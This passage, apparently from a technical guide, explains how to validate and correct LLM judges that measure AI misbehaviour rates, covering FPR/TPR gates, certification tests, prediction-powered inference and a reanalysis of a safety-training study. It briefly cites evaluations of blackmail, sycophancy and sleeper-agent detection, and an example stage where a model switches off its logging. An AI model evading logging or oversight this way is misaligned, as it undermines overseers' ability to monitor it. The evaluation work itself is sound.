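An AUROC gate of 0.9 would pass the sleeper-agent detector described earlier, even though the detector misses most positives when false alarms have to be very rare. A gate could instead require a TPR of at least 80% and an FPR of at most 1%, at a cut-off the evaluator chose on other transcripts. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 1% takes about 300 negatives with no false alarms. The judge also has to catch at least 88 of 100 positives for the lower bound on its TPR to exceed 80%.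 This takes more labelling than an agreement check on 50 transcripts, but it tests the two rates that determine the judge's results.

Another decision is whether the judge has to pass separately for each behaviour. Reynolds had a judge label 54 model outputs in six ways, including whether the target had completed its task, whether it had refused and whether the output carried a safety risk. The judge agreed with Reynolds's own labels 81% of the time on average, which would pass an 80% gate on the average. Yet it gave the right risk label to none of the 11 outputs that Reynolds had labelled as risky. It agreed most often on refusals, at 98.1%, but only two outputs were refusals, so a judge that never reported one would have scored 96.3%.

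Average accuracy can even favour a judge that ignores a difficult category. Reynolds tested three judges on the same outputs, and only one judged task success more accurately than a judge that always gave the most common answer. When that judge could see what each item was meant to elicit, it never used the label "partial success", so it missed all 11 partial successes.

Separate gates prevent this, but they require many more labels. A judge with a true agreement of 95% on each of four behaviours, tested on 200 labels for each, would pass all four lower-bound gates only 24% of the time. For the effects in the planned study, Reynolds proposes a statistical model that pools the estimates, pulling each one towards the average to reduce noise. In a gate for judges, pooling could hide a behaviour that the judge handles unusually badly, because it would raise the estimate for that behaviour. It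 is safer to require a separate pass for every behaviour that the claim names, and to name fewer behaviours if labels are scarce.

### After a failed gate

The evaluator should decide before running the test what to do if there is a failure. Under Naboulsi's preregistered plan, as amended before the main study, Naboulsi would record a formal change to the plan if more than 8% of the software's confirmations were wrong. When that happened, the judge examined all 6,852 confirmed citations that could change a result and called 27% of them fabricated.

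One of the main findings was that asking the trained assistants for citations led them to fabricate more often than asking only for a long answer did. Naboulsi reported a gap of 12.6 percentage points before the correction and 28.4 after it, so the failed step affected the size of the effect but not its direction.

If no better judge is available, people can label a smaller sample and the evaluator can base the claim on those labels alone. For example, if they read 300 randomly chosen transcripts and find no cases, the rate in the full set is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided they didn't miss any. Reading them takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. The bound is looser than one from thousands of judged transcripts, but it doesn't depend on the judge.

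If a judge passes for blackmail but fails for sycophancy, the evaluator may also be able to narrow the claim to blackmail alone. Reynolds treats the narrowed claim as a new one that needs a fresh test, because the evaluator chose it after seeing which results were good. Improvement on an unrelated measure can't justify the original claim.

If neither option is practical, the evaluator should not publish a rate. Having a person read the flagged transcripts and confirm even one case would still show that the behaviour occurs, though not how often.

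## Working out the accuracy a claim needs

Instead of borrowing a round number for the required accuracy, a developer can calculate how good a judge has to be, and how many human labels it needs, to support a claim such as "the true rate is below 5%". For example, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 reports, on average, a rate of 5.0% for a model that never misbehaves and 9.25% for a model that misbehaves in exactly 5% of transcripts. A reported rate above 5% can therefore be compatible with the claim, but the developer has to work out how far below 9.25% it must be.

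### A test for "below 5%"

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the true rate is 5% or more, and the developer has to produce evidence against it. Passing a model whose true rate is 5% or more is a false certification. The test is designed to keep the chance of this error below a chosen level, which is also 5% here.

The test uses a large set of transcripts that only the judge has scored and a smaller set with human labels, which supplies estimates of the TPR and FPR. The first step converts the bound into the rate that the judge would report at that bound:

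shifted bound = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × bound

For the judge above, this is 9.25%. The second step subtracts a margin for bad luck:

critical value = shifted bound − 1.645 × √(V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

The model passes if the judge-reported rate is below the critical value. The factor 1.645 is there because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its centre. The three variance terms are

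V₁ = shifted bound × (1 − shifted bound) / judged transcripts

V₂ = bound² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / labelled positives

V₃ = (1 − bound)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / labelled negatives

V₁ allows for random variation in which transcripts the judge scored. V₂ and V₃ allow for errors in the estimated TPR and FPR. At the bound, 95% of transcripts are negatives and 5% are positives, so an error in the FPR moves the shifted bound 19 times as far as an equal error in the TPR.

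Suppose the developer has 10,000 judged transcripts, 100 labelled positives and 100 labelled negatives. Then V₁ is 0.0000084, V₂ is 0.0000023 and V₃ is 0.0004287. The margin is 3.4 percentage points, and the critical value is about 5.8%. The judge reports 5.8% on average when the true rate is about 0.9%, so a model is expected to pass only if its true rate is below about 0.9%. Even a model that never misbehaves would pass only about two thirds of the time.

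V₃ makes up almost 98% of the variance, so judging more transcripts would hardly help. Judging a million transcripts instead of 10,000 would raise the highest true rate expected to pass from 0.94% to 0.98%. With 1,000 labelled negatives instead of 100, the critical value would rise to 8.0%, and a model with a true rate under about 3.6% would be expected to pass.

### What the guarantee covers

Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of a false certification is at most the chosen 5% plus a remainder that shrinks as the square root of each of the three sample sizes grows. They call this a finite-sample guarantee, but they don't say how large the remainder is, so the 5% limit is not strictly guaranteed for small samples.

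For the design above, using the exact distribution of false alarms among the 100 negatives gives a risk of about 2%, which is lower than promised. The risk can also be higher than promised. Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm and really catches 75% of positives, but the developer has only ten labelled positives. The judge will sometimes catch nine or all ten of them by luck, and a model with a true rate of exactly 5% then passes about 11% of the time. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may fail for tiny label sets and rare failures, and suggest using exact binomial limits in those cases.

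The 5% is also an average over all the label sets the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky set can make a false certification almost certain. In one of the paper's examples, a small language model misclassified 41% of tweets, and the test was for an error rate below 30%. A set of 25 human labels gave an estimate of 53% for the judge's FPR, which raised the shifted bound to 67%. The judge-reported rate was 45%, below this bound, so the model passed.

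If a judge's TPR is higher than its FPR, the share of transcripts it flags should, on average, be at least as high as its FPR, so a reported rate of 45% doesn't fit with an FPR of 53%. A developer who finds a reported rate well below the estimated FPR should investigate before claiming a pass, because either the labelled sample was unrepresentative by chance or the judge behaves differently on the new transcripts. If the developer reuses one unrepresentative label set for several models, it can wrongly pass all of them.

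The test also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the target model's transcripts as on the labelled ones. Suppose the developer has 1,000 labelled negatives, but the target's misbehaviour is subtle, so the judge catches 60% of it instead of 90%. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the judge would flag 7.75% of transcripts on average, which is below the critical value of 8.0%. The model would therefore pass about two thirds of the time.

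### A good AUROC at the wrong cut-off

Suppose another judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. With 100 labels of each kind, its critical value is about 9.3%. Even a model that never misbehaves is expected to fail, because the judge would flag 10% of its outputs on average. Under the equal-variance normal model, this judge has an AUROC of about 0.965, which would pass a gate of 0.9 or 0.95.

The same judge becomes useful with a stricter cut-off. Under the same statistical model, a cut-off that reduces the FPR to 0.01 also reduces the TPR to about 0.59. The critical value falls to 2.3%, but false alarms fall further, so a model with a true rate under about 2.2% is expected to pass. For this claim, removing nine tenths of the false alarms is worth losing a third of the detections.

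The 2.2% is rough, because the developer should expect only one false alarm among the 100 labelled negatives. The chance of seeing none is 37%, and the formula would then treat the FPR as zero with no uncertainty. Underestimating the FPR lowers the shifted bound, so this mistake doesn't make a false certification more likely.

As with any tuning, the developer must choose the cut-off on separate transcripts. If the developer has to reuse the same transcripts, Feng and colleagues recommend a standard correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error among the options tried.

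### When human labels alone do better

A developer could also ignore the judge, have people label a random sample of transcripts, and test the share that they mark as positive. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test is more likely than this one to pass a model that deserves to pass. Writing r for the true rate, the condition (their Theorem 5.4) is

(TPR − FPR)² > [bound² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / r + (1 − bound)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / (1 − r)] / [r × (1 − r)]

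It assumes that both tests use the same random sample of human labels and that judged transcripts are unlimited. The left side measures how well the judge separates positives from negatives, and the right side measures how much uncertainty the judge's estimated error rates add.

For the judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the left side is 0.72. With a bound of 25% and a true rate of 15%, the right side is 0.54, so the judge helps. With a bound of 5% and a true rate of 1%, the right side is 6.6. This judge fails the condition at every true rate below 5%, so a developer with a large random sample of labels would do better without it.

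For small label sets the condition is too hard on the judge, because the derivation understates how far below the bound the human-only result has to fall. It is safer to calculate the critical values directly, as in this table for a bound of 5% and 10,000 judged transcripts:

| Method | Human labels | Critical value | Expected to pass if the true rate is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, TPR 0.90, FPR 0.05 | 100 positives, 100 negatives | 5.8% | 0.9% |
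| Judge, TPR 0.90, FPR 0.05 | 100 positives, 1,000 negatives | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Judge, TPR 0.90, FPR 0.10 | 100 positives, 100 negatives | 9.3% | (no rate) |
| Judge, TPR 0.59, FPR 0.01 | 100 positives, 100 negatives | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Judge, TPR 0.90, FPR 0.01 | 100 positives, 100 negatives | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| People only | 200 at random | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| People only | 1,100 at random | 3.9% | 3.9% |

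With an FPR of 0.05, the judge does worse than the same number of random human labels in both designs. This comparison understates the judge's disadvantage, because finding 100 positives usually means reading many more than 100 transcripts. With an FPR of 0.01 and a TPR of 0.90, the judge does better than people alone.

The experiments in *Noisy but Valid* follow the same pattern, with much looser bounds. In simulations with a bound of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, false certifications stayed within 5% even when the judge flagged most negatives. With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, the judge-based test passed safe models much more often than the human-only test. This advantage disappeared at an FPR of 0.50. Results were broadly similar in tests on toxic comments, hateful tweets and the safety of a small chatbot's answers, where the judge helped when it was accurate.

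Feng and colleagues also compared their test with an "oracle" version that knows the judge's TPR and FPR exactly. The oracle always outperformed the practical methods. In the worked example, knowing both rates exactly would remove V₂ and V₃ and raise the critical value from 5.8% to 8.8%. A model would then be expected to pass if its true rate were under 4.4%, compared with under 0.9% when the developer estimates the error rates from 100 labels of each kind. So this judge is useless for the claim mostly because the developer doesn't know its FPR exactly, and much less because of the false alarms themselves.

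Restricting the TPR and FPR to a plausible range can narrow the gap. This makes the test more likely to pass a safe model, but it can lead to false certifications if the range is wrong. A follow-up paper by Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derives the range from the human labels and estimates the true rate, TPR and FPR together. This method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated rate by up to about 9%, and a version that treats transcripts separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. They come with some bias, which is reasonable when estimating a rate but riskier when setting a bound, because mean squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, while only underestimates cause false certifications.

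### A gate for a bound

A gate for a bound should limit the FPR at a stated cut-off and require enough labelled negatives to measure it. How many are enough depends on how close to the bound the developer expects the model to be. If the true rate is r, the model is expected to pass when

(TPR − FPR) × (bound − r) > 1.645 × √(V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

To have, say, an 80% chance of passing, the developer can replace 1.645 with about 2.5. For a bound of 5% and a true rate of 2%, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 then needs about 450 labelled negatives and 100 labelled positives. With an FPR of 0.10 it needs about 1,000 negatives, and with an FPR of 0.01 about 80, although the approximation is poor with so few. Without a judge, people would need to label about 250 random transcripts. A developer who does this calculation before any labelling may find that the judge isn't worth validating for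 this claim.

The TPR needs a minimum too, because a low TPR shrinks the left side of the condition and an overestimated one can cause a false certification. The gate suggested earlier, with a TPR of at least 80% and an FPR of at most 1%, would work well here. With 100 labelled positives and 300 labelled negatives, a judge exactly at those limits would be expected to pass a model with a true rate under about 3.7%, compared with about 3.2% if people labelled 400 random transcripts instead.

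A bound of 1% needs a different gate. If the judge flags 1% of negatives, then at a true rate of 1% more than half of its flags are false alarms, and small errors in the estimated false positive rate can again determine the result. A gate should therefore be stated together with the bound it was calculated for.

### What zero cases can show

If people read n independent transcripts and find no cases of a behaviour, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this "rule of three" to public sets of harmful prompts. If a model gave no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, its true rate would be below 0.57% at the same confidence level. But a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would still give none on AdvBench 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the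 largest of the eight sets the paper reviews has 2,100.

These figures assume that nobody overlooks a harmful answer. With a judge, a transcript counts as a case only if it shows the behaviour and the judge flags it, which happens with probability TPR × true rate. The bound therefore becomes

true rate < 3 / (n × TPR)

If a judge misses half of all positives, the bound doubles. When it misses every case of some new kind of misbehaviour, its results provide no evidence about that kind, no matter how many transcripts it scores.

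The FPR matters in a different way. A judge with an FPR of 0.05 would flag about 500 of 10,000 harmless transcripts, so it can't produce a clean result by itself. One solution is to raise the cut-off until the false alarms stop, but that also lowers the TPR. The other is to have people read every flagged transcript. The table compares cut-offs for the judge with an AUROC of 0.965 on 10,000 transcripts, again under the normal model, with ten minutes of reading per flag:

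| FPR | TPR | Flags expected if nothing is there | Reading time | Bound if people confirm none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12 | 1 | 10 minutes | 0.24% |
| 1% | 0.59 | 100 | 17 hours | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1,000 | 167 hours | 0.03% |

With the strictest cut-off, the judge flags almost nothing and people have very little to read, but this supports the weakest claim because the judge would miss seven out of eight cases. The middle row gives the best trade-off between reading time and the strength of the claim. People who spent the same 17 hours reading 100 random transcripts and found nothing could only say that the rate is below 3%. The judge is therefore very useful as a filter for human readers, even though it could not pass a faultless model under a 5% bound with its original cut-off.

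The bounds in the table treat the TPR as known. If the developer estimated it at 0.59 because the judge caught 59 of 100 labelled positives, the true TPR could be as low as 0.49. Allowing for both uncertainties at once raises the bound from 0.05% to about 0.08%. Because the claim is that the target model produced no failures, the labelled positives also have to come from other models, and they may be more blatant than the target's own failures would be.

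For a finding of absence, people should always read every flag, because one confirmed case refutes the claim and any unread flag could be that case. For a bound, they should read every flag when there are fewer flags than the labelled negatives the test would otherwise need. Once people have removed the false alarms, the FPR is close to zero and V₃ disappears. If the judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 scores only 2,000 transcripts and the true rate is 1%, it flags about 117, which take 20 hours to read. With 100 labelled positives for measuring the TPR, a model is then expected to pass if its true rate is under about 4.1%. Labelling 1,000 negatives instead would take 167 hours, and the true rate would have to be under 3.6%.

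This depends on the readers judging the flags correctly, and it takes a lot of reading when the behaviour is common. If a model misbehaves in 30% of 10,000 transcripts, readers don't need to check 3,000 flags to learn that its rate exceeds a 5% bound.

This method cannot measure very rare behaviours. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points to earlier work on how many trials it takes to demonstrate very small failure probabilities, and to a technique called multilevel splitting that requires fewer trials. Evaluators start some runs from an intermediate state, such as one where the model has already found a way to switch off its logging, and multiply the probabilities of the stages. If one run in 50 reaches that state and one in 40 of the runs from there switches off the logging, the overall rate is one in 2,000, but each stage is common enough to measure. Evaluators still have to count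 the judge's misses at each stage it scores.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines human labels and judge scores without estimating the TPR or FPR. It uses the human labels to measure how much the judge overcounts or undercounts on average:

estimate = judge-reported rate − (judge's rate in the labelled sample − human rate in the labelled sample)

For example, suppose a judge flags 6.7% of 10,000 transcripts, and people label another 500 chosen at random. In those 500, people find ten positives (2.0%) and the judge flags 34 (6.8%). The judge overcounts by 4.8 percentage points, so the estimated true rate is 1.9%.

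The method is unbiased whatever kind of mistakes the judge makes, but that doesn't make it precise. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

estimate = human rate + weight × (judge-reported rate − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. When the judge and the human labellers both answer yes or no, the best weight is roughly the judge's precision minus the share of positives among the transcripts it doesn't flag. In the example, the best weight is about 0.25 because about a quarter of the judge's flags are correct.

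Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for these methods and for the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which corrects the judge-reported rate using the estimated TPR and FPR. Applied to the example, with a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 0.05 and a true rate of 2%, they give these standard errors:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
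|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.19 |
| PPI | 1.02 |
| 500 human labels alone | 0.63 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.55 |

Both Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI do worse than using the human labels alone. PPI++ does slightly better, with a gain equivalent to about 140 extra human labels. If the judge's false positive rate were 0.01, PPI++ would make the 500 labels as informative as about 1,100.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that the best-weighted PPI++ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Rogan–Gladen is less precise because it uses the labelled sample only to measure the judge's errors, and ignores what a random sample also shows directly about how common the behaviour is. Modelling those errors does not itself reduce precision, since fitting the true rate, TPR and FPR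 together by maximum likelihood is as precise as the best-weighted PPI++. Feng and colleagues' test ignores the same information as Rogan–Gladen, which helps explain why PPI methods usually outperformed it in their experiments. They argue in its defence that its TPR and FPR show what is wrong with a judge.

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other chatbots. They treated a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as labelled, had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to reveal almost anything about the true rate. Those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. But the standard formula would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points from the labelled votes alone. The judges were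 only modestly better than chance at predicting votes, and combining them with human labels did not narrow the intervals.

PPI in this form needs the labelled transcripts to be a random sample of the ones behind the claim. In the example, a sample with equal numbers of positives and negatives would give a human rate of 50% and a judge's rate of 47.5%, so PPI would add 2.5 points to the reported rate instead of subtracting 4.8. A TPR and an FPR measured on the same sample would still be correct. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared Rogan–Gladen with its own method, which converts judge scores into expected human labels. When the labelled set contained too many or too few positives, its method was wrong by up to 14 percentage points, while the average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.7 points.

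The choice of method therefore depends mainly on where the labels come from. If people can label a random sample of the target model's own transcripts, PPI++ is better for both estimates and bounds, as long as the sample contains more than a handful of positives. If the evaluator chose transcripts by the judge's score and recorded each one's chance of selection, PPI still works once the labels are weighted using those chances. Feng and colleagues' test is better when the positives come from other models or from a deliberately enriched set with unknown selection chances. The test then relies entirely on the judge having the same TPR and FPR on the target model as on the labelled transcripts, which the evaluator has to check separately.

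## Rereading a result once the judge's errors are disclosed

Readers of a published misbehaviour rate can't test the judge themselves. If the evaluator discloses the judge's TPR and FPR at the cut-off used, though, they can correct the rate with one line of arithmetic:

true rate = (judge-reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. It is the earlier equation for the judge-reported rate, solved for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval.

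Suppose a report gives misbehaviour rates of 12% for model A and 8% for model B, and the judge has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05. A's corrected rate is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%, and B's is 0.03 / 0.75, or 4.0%. Both rates fall, but A's is now 2.3 times B's instead of 1.5 times.

The correction works even if positives are much more common in the validation set than in the transcripts behind the claim, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both. Unlike multiplying by precision, it also accounts for positives the judge misses.

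### How uncertain a corrected rate is

Write R for the judge-reported rate and T for the corrected one. If the judge scored n transcripts, and people labelled P positives and N negatives to measure its errors, the standard error of the corrected rate is given by

SE² = [R(1 − R)/n + T² × TPR(1 − TPR)/P + (1 − T)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/N] / (TPR − FPR)²

With 1,000 judged transcripts, 100 labelled positives and 100 labelled negatives, model A's corrected rate has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. More than three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate.

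*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adjusts this formula for small samples. It adds one flagged and one unflagged transcript to each labelled class when calculating the TPR and FPR, and about two of each to the judged transcripts. It then shifts the interval's centre slightly and cuts off anything below 0% or above 100%. The resulting intervals are 1.9% to 14.6% for A and 0% to 9.2% for B.

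An ordinary interval around A's reported rate would run from 10% to 14%. It looks far more precise than the corrected one only because it treats the judge as perfect, and it doesn't contain the corrected estimate. In the paper's simulations with a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3, 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, the ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at the few rates where misses and false alarms nearly cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On real votes between chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals were also reliable, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

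Evaluators can narrow the interval by choosing how many labels to collect in each class. The paper's rule of thumb is

negatives per positive = (1/R − 1) × √(FPR / miss rate)

where the miss rate is one minus the TPR. For model A this gives about 3.7, so 200 labels should be split into roughly 157 negatives and 43 positives. That makes the interval about 13% narrower than an even split does. The paper suggests estimating the error rates first from a pilot with perhaps ten labels per class. But when the FPR is 5%, ten negatives contain no false alarms 60% of the time, so the pilot is only a rough guide.

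The same method can correct a distribution of severity grades. The evaluator measures how often the judge gives each grade to transcripts of each true grade, instead of measuring a TPR and an FPR. In a simulation with six grades and a judge that avoided the extremes, 50 of 1,000 items belonged in the lowest grade. The judge put about 40 there, and the correction raised this to 54. The corrected counts were noisier, with standard errors up to about five times as large in the middle grades. A five-grade scale has 20 separate error rates to estimate, so it often helps to merge rare grades first.

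### Negative estimates and weak judges

The formula gives a negative answer whenever the judge-reported rate is below the FPR. If the judge above flags 4% of a third model's transcripts, the corrected rate is −1.3%. This is usually due to chance variation in one of the samples, and it is sensible to report an estimate of 0% with the upper end of the interval, here 3.8%. An average of several such results should use the original negative values, because replacing them with zeros raises the average.

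A very low reported rate causes a different problem. If the judge flags only 0.5% of the transcripts, the whole interval falls below zero, and cutting it off at zero leaves an interval from 0% to 0%. This is a sign that the judge's FPR on these transcripts is well below the 5% measured on the labelled ones, so the correction doesn't apply and the interval doesn't prove that the behaviour never occurs.

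The correction also fails when the TPR is close to the FPR, because dividing by the small difference between them magnifies every error in the numerator. In one case described below, the difference was 0.09 and the interval for a model's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. If the TPR is below the FPR, a higher reported rate gives a lower corrected one.

Even with a usable judge, the corrected rate can be less accurate than the original. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites work by the epidemiologist Greiner showing that the correction can increase the mean squared error, because it removes bias but adds noise. An evaluator with such a judge should try another cut-off or judge, or rely mainly on human labels. PPI++ relies on human labels automatically when the judge is poor, by giving the judge little weight.

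### When the judge's errors differ between models

The corrected rates of 9.3% and 4.0% assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. Suppose that separate labels give an FPR of 0.06 on A and 0.02 on B, with a TPR of 0.80 on both. Then A's corrected rate is 0.06 / 0.74, or 8.1%, and B's is 0.06 / 0.78, or 7.7%. The gap shrinks from 5.3 percentage points to 0.4. An evaluator who looked only at the overall FPR could easily miss this, because it would still be 0.05 if three quarters of the labelled negatives came from A.

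When a reader applies the same TPR and FPR to both models, the correction divides the reported gap by TPR − FPR. As long as the TPR is above the FPR, the corrected gap is larger than the reported one and in the same direction. If the judge has made the less safe model look safer, this correction makes the mistake bigger.

The shared correction can also make the mistake look certain. With 1,000 judged transcripts per model and 100 labels in each class, it gives a gap between A and B of 5.3 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 8.9. Using separate error rates for each model, each measured on 100 positives and 100 negatives, gives a gap of 0.4 points, with an interval from about −7 to 8. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty. One hundred negatives per model wouldn't reliably show that the false-alarm rates differ, since six false alarms against two is not statistically significant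 (p = 0.28). An 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 375 negatives per model.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* derives the error that borrowed rates cause. In the terms used here, if a reader corrects A's rate using the TPR and FPR measured on B, then in large samples

error = [true rate of A × (TPR on A − TPR on B) + (1 − true rate of A) × (FPR on A − FPR on B)] / (TPR on B − FPR on B)

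The paper studies how often models answer questions correctly, which is usually more than half the time, so differences in TPR affect its results more than differences in FPR. Most misbehaviour occurs less than half the time, so differences in FPR matter more. At a true rate of 8%, a one-point difference in FPR shifts the result about 11 times as far as a one-point difference in TPR.

This suggests a quick test for any published comparison. If the TPRs are equal, a difference in FPR can explain the whole reported gap once it reaches

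reported gap / (1 − true rate)

For A and B this is about 4.3 points. For rare behaviours it is almost the same as the reported gap, so a reader can ask whether the judge's FPR might plausibly differ by that much between the two models.

### A comparison that came out backwards

The paper also tests these methods on real data with known answers. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A "positive" here is a correct answer, not misbehaviour.

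In biology, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
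| PPI++ with each model's own labels | 14.2 | 9.0 to 19.5 |
| True lead | 4.8 | |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, which made Gemma, the better model, look worse. Applying a shared correction to both models more than doubled the error. Correcting each model separately removed most of the bias, but the judge was so poor at telling Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones (a TPR minus FPR of 0.09) that the interval was useless. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. It did much the same with a second judge, but both tests used the same random split of the questions, so one unlucky draw may explain both overestimates.

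An evaluator could have detected the biology problem by comparing TPR − FPR for the two models, since the difference was −0.29, with an interval well away from zero. The same check would have missed the problem on mathematics questions, where the difference was −0.12 and not statistically significant (interval −0.25 to 0.02). Gemma was actually ahead by 0.3 points there, but the shared correction put it behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The paper rightly treats these checks as warnings, not as proof that a comparison is sound.

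A judge's errors can also cancel when two models are compared. On law questions, Mistral Large put the models' accuracy at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The reported gap was almost exactly right, though both rates were 39 points too high. A reader who sees only the gap therefore can't tell whether the judge measured both rates correctly or made errors that cancelled.

### Rereading a safety-training result

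Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested Staged-Competence, a new way of training models to refuse harmful requests. The standard method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe responses in random order. Staged-Competence instead presents the pairs in stages, from easy to hard. They started from models whose safeguards had been removed, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses on three benchmarks of harmful requests. On average across three models, the judge labelled 23.5% of responses harmful with standard DPO and 9.9% with Staged-Competence.

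To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 100 responses that it had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe, without seeing its verdicts or which training method had produced each response. The judge agreed with them on 93%. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were harmful responses that the judge had called safe. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their harmful response rates are "mild under-estimates" and that the improvement is, if anything, conservative.

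Whether "mild" is right depends on how often the judge labels a response safe. Suppose it flags 10% of all responses and 99% of those flags are right. The harmful responses it caught are then 9.9% of the total. If 13% of the unflagged responses are also harmful, they add another 11.7%, which brings the true rate to about 22%, more than twice the reported rate. Because the 13% comes from only 100 responses, the interval for the true rate runs from roughly 17% to 29%.

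Staged-Competence is in almost exactly this position, with a reported rate of 9.9%. The 93% agreement applies only to a sample in which half the responses were flagged. If 9.9% were flagged, and the judge's accuracy on flagged and on unflagged responses stayed the same, agreement would be 88%. A judge that called every response safe would reach 78%.

However, the 13% may not apply to every training method. The sample also included responses from the original models without safeguards, about 85% of whose responses the judge had flagged. When nearly everything a model writes is harmful, a response that the judge calls safe is more likely to be a miss. It may therefore be more reasonable to assume that the judge's TPR and FPR are the same for each method. The sample doesn't give these directly, because the researchers chose it by the judge's verdicts, but reweighting gives an estimate. If the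 three groups of models contributed equally to the pool of responses, about 39% of the pool was flagged, the TPR was about 0.83 and the FPR about 0.007. The two assumptions lead to different corrected rates:

| Assumption | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.5% | 9.9% | 13.6 |
| 13% of unflagged responses are harmful for each method | 33.2% | 21.5% | 11.7 |
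| TPR of 0.83 and FPR of 0.007 for each method | 27.6% | 11.1% | 16.5 |

The reported improvement is conservative under the last assumption but not under the one before it, and neither assumption is certain. A constant TPR of 0.83 would imply a rate of 102% for the original models, which is impossible. This could be sampling error, or the judge's TPR could be higher than 0.83 on the original models' blatant harm and lower on the harm the trained models produce. In the second case, the last row understates the trained models' rates.

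The finding that Staged-Competence is safer than standard DPO is much more secure than either method's estimated rate of harmful responses, including the claim that only about 10% of responses remain harmful. If the judge catches 83% of harmful responses from standard DPO, it would have to catch only about a third of those from Staged-Competence for the two methods to be equally harmful. A difference that large is possible but unlikely.

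Labelling another hundred responses would largely settle the question. If people read 100 unflagged responses from the Staged-Competence models, they should find about two harmful ones under the constant-TPR assumption and about 13 under the other. The paper also reports a 16.5-point fall in the success of jailbreak attacks, but the labelled sample came only from the three benchmarks, so readers have no measured error rates to correct that figure.

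### What each level of disclosure allows

How far a reader can go depends on what the evaluator has published. The table returns to models A and B, with reported rates of 12% and 8%, and shows what a reader could conclude at each level, leaving sampling error aside:

| What the evaluator discloses | True rate of A | True rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the judge's errors | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
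| 94% agreement with people on a random sample | 6% to 18% | 2% to 14% |
| An AUROC of 0.96 | 20% if the FPR is 1%, 6% if it is 7% | 13% if the FPR is 1%, 1% if it is 7% |
| One TPR and FPR for both models | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| A TPR and FPR for each model | 8.1% | 7.7% |

Percent agreement is useful here, despite its poor reputation, because it limits how far the judge-reported rate can be from the true rate. The difference between the two rates is false alarms minus misses, each as a share of all transcripts. That can't be larger than false alarms plus misses, which is the rate of disagreement. So if the judge and people disagree on 6% of transcripts, the true rate is within 6 percentage points of the reported one. This holds only if the evaluator labelled a random sample of the judged transcripts. If the sample pools several models, the limit applies to their average rate and not to each model.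 The limit is also useless for rare behaviours, because with a reported rate of 1%, 6% disagreement would allow a true rate anywhere from 0% to 7%.

A reader can infer less about the rate from the AUROC alone, because it doesn't specify a cut-off. The table shows two possible cut-offs under the equal-variance normal model.
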